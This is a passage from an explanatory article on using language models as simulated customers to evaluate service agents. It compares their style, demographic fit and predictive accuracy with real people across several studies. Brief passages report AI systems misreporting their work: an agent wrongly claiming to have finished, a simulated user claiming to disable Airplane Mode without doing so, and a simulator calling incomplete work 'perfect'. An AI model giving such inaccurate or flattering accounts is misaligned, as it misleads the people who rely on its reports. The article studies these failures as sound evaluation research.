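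The simulators made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. When the agent asked one customer for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three messages, while the person needed eight.

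People also pushed back more than simulated users when something went wrong. In one airline task, the agent looked up a different reservation from the one the customer wanted to change. The person playing the customer told it twice that it had the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

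### What the likeness index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover the user's behaviour: style, how much information they give and when, how they express and resolve uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent. The sixth compares the agent's success when dealing with people to its success when dealing with the simulator, on tasks of similar difficulty.

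For each behaviour, the researchers double the smaller of the two rates and divide by their sum. If people do something in 10% of turns and the simulator does it in 2%, the score is 2 × 2 / 12, or 33 out of 100. A simulator that did it in 50% of turns would also score 33. Only the ratio matters, so a simulator that did something in 0.2% of turns when people did it in 1% would get the same score, although hardly any messages would differ.

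Here are the scores for four of the simulators, and for groups of people compared with one another:

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Agent's success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
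| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

The index is a reasonable summary of how closely a simulator resembles people, but it doesn't rank simulators by how well they predict results. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. For a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed with people, the "Agent's success" column matters most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did as well in that column as another group of people would, despite its low index. GPT-5.1 was much more lifelike but predicted success less well.

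The behaviour scores are also approximate because they rely on matching words and patterns. The score for reactions to errors counts angry words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The people were also only acting as customers, and a customer who has really lost money may be less patient.

Simulators are no better as judges of the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. Some tasks have faulty answers, and some people may have believed the agent when it wrongly said it had finished.

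The researchers tried telling the simulator to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it sounded uncertain about twice as often as people did, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately than before.

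### Which people does the simulator resemble?

All the participants in that study lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their main language. An earlier study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026), included participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

They first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could easily mistake this nine-point gap for an improvement in the agent.

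People then attempted 18 of the tasks, four each, with the same agent. The researchers compared the agent's success with each group to its success with a GPT-4o customer, at six levels of difficulty. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
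| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulator matched real people least closely for Indian participants and speakers of African American English. With about 40 people per group and six levels of difficulty, chance alone would produce a gap of several points, so the smaller differences in the last column may be due to chance.

The difference between the two American groups is better supported because the researchers also recruited older people in the US. Across all ages, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55 it was 19 percentage points, though only 22 of the African American English speakers were that old. Since one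 group was white and the other Black, the study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference.

Changing the simulator's prompt made it match some groups better and others worse. A less polite simulator matched African American English speakers and Indian and Kenyan participants better, but matched Standard American English speakers and Nigerians worse. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city brought it closer to Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and city moved it further from Kenyan participants.

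### Do simulators make agents look better or worse?

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated users underestimate agents on the hardest tasks, which seems to contradict the inflated success rates in the March study. Most of the conflict comes from how they defined difficulty. They counted a task as hardest if the agent failed all five times with the simulated customer, so the simulated success rate on those tasks was zero by definition, and the rate with real people could not be lower. The agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time.

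Some of those tasks may just have had unlucky runs. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each run will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). When the researchers reran the tasks with the less polite simulator, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level.

Across all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% with US participants, so the simulator overestimated the agent's overall success, as it did in March. These averages don't show the errors on individual tasks. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost the same as with the simulator, but the gap between the two averaged 11.7 points across levels of difficulty.

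Simulated conversations may also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but 24% of the failures with people. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people. A developer who studied only simulated failures might spend too much time on the agent's use of its tools and too little on customers who misread a question or leave something out.

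But blame is hard to assign, because a better agent might have noticed the omission and asked about it. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) attributes only 21% of the tau2-bench failures with real users to the users themselves.

### Training a model to write like a user

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, clear and agreeable, which may make them bad at playing customers who are none of these things. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's side of a conversation.

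The training data for UserLM-8B came from 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details so that UserLM-8B couldn't simply copy them. UserLM-8B learned to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would stop.

UserLM-8B resembled people much more closely than GPT-4o did when told to play a user. A program that detects AI-written text gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real ones and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B was also better at keeping to its role. In one test, the user asks a quiz question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. UserLM-8B avoided answering its own question 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

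On 65 maths and programming tasks, an assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o simulating the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks, and UserLM-8B made some tasks harder in ways that people might not. It gave the assistant less of the necessary information and often added requirements, such as forbidding certain built-in functions.

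The March study ranked UserLM-8B well below many ordinary chatbots, with an index of 62.0. The two studies tested it on different tasks. A person asking ChatGPT for help can phrase a request however they like, but a τ-bench customer has to keep to a detailed set of facts and preferences. UserLM-8B is a small model that learned from vague summaries. In the customer-service tests, it gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

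The tau2-bench analysis suggests that these mistakes caused most of the agent's failures with UserLM-8B. The agent succeeded 22% of the time with UserLM-8B and 61% of the time with people, and UserLM-8B caused 75% of the failures in its conversations. After Kantharuban and Mueller excluded failures caused by the user or the test software, the agent's success rate was 70% with UserLM-8B and 75% with people. An agent's low score with a simulator is not enough to tell whether the simulator is realistically difficult or imitates users badly.

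Training on the right kind of conversation may help. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained several very small models on 87,677 support chats from a telecoms company. Volunteers who compared complete chats without knowing which were real found the best model's almost as realistic as the real ones, and GPT-4o-mini's the least realistic. A program could still tell the best model's chats from real ones 98% of the time, so the chats as a whole differed from real ones in ways the volunteers didn't notice. The models also wrote both sides of the chats, so the study didn't test whether they could predict another agent's success.

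### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), published in September, tests whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they are realistic. Seven models each played the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. Each simulator tried each task only once, but that difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

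In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its instructions. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one simulator opened with its name and phone number. This fault lowered the agent's success by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. A developer looking only at the success rate wouldn't notice that the test had become easier.

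Abandoning or changing the user's goal was rarer but lowered success much more, by about 52 points. Simulated users also claim to do things they haven't done. In one phone-support task, the simulated user said it was turning off Airplane Mode but never used the tool to do so, and the agent still passed.

More expensive models didn't always behave better. Gemma 31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations and cost under two cents per conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8% and cost about 18 cents.

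These figures depend on Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the marking criteria and applied them. A separate check of the phone-support tasks found 54 conversations in which the simulated user skipped a required action, and 23 of them had passed every criterion. A simulated user that follows its instructions can still be unrealistic. For example, a real customer might well open with their name and phone number, which the test forbids.

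Some developers now check for these faults before choosing a simulator. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, uses GLM-5.2, which was chosen from three candidates after GPT-5.6 Sol checked them for mistakes, including ones serious enough to change the result.

### What developers can conclude from simulated users

Simulated users are good for finding faults. If an agent cancels the wrong order in a simulated conversation, the developer can read the transcript, fix the problem and run the task again. The fault is worth fixing even if the simulated customer was unrealistically polite, as long as it followed its instructions.

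Simulated users can also support broad comparisons between agents, as long as the simulator stays the same. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested how well simulators reproduce real users' preferences among nine agents. The best simulator's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the real one, which means it put about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. Another simulator was more lifelike but got about 10 pairs wrong. A model judged both the real and the simulated users' satisfaction from their messages, so its mistakes may affect both rankings.

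A simulated user can rate poor work as highly as good work. In one example, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent supplied both images, while another supplied only instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers also gave simulators ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. The behavioural measures from the March study detected none of them. Those measures compare averages over many conversations, so a simulator that pursues the wrong goal can still score well if it asks in the right style. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had chosen both the faults and the measures.

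High satisfaction isn't evidence of success. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 agents in simulated conversations. A model's satisfaction ratings ranked the agents in nearly the same order as an objective check of their work, but the ratings were otherwise unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task.

A simulated success rate of 75% isn't good evidence that an agent will succeed with 75% of people, and it's even weaker evidence of how the agent will do with a group whose speech the simulator doesn't reproduce. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to see whether the main conclusions hold.

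That smaller test can use fairly few conversations if the developer only needs to catch large errors. With 200 independent conversations and a true success rate near 60%, the measured rate will usually fall within about 7 points of the truth. That is enough to detect the largest inflation in the March study, where 63.6% became 77.8%, but not to tell whether one agent is three points better than another. For a dialect that only ten of the 200 people speak, the margin is about 30 points.
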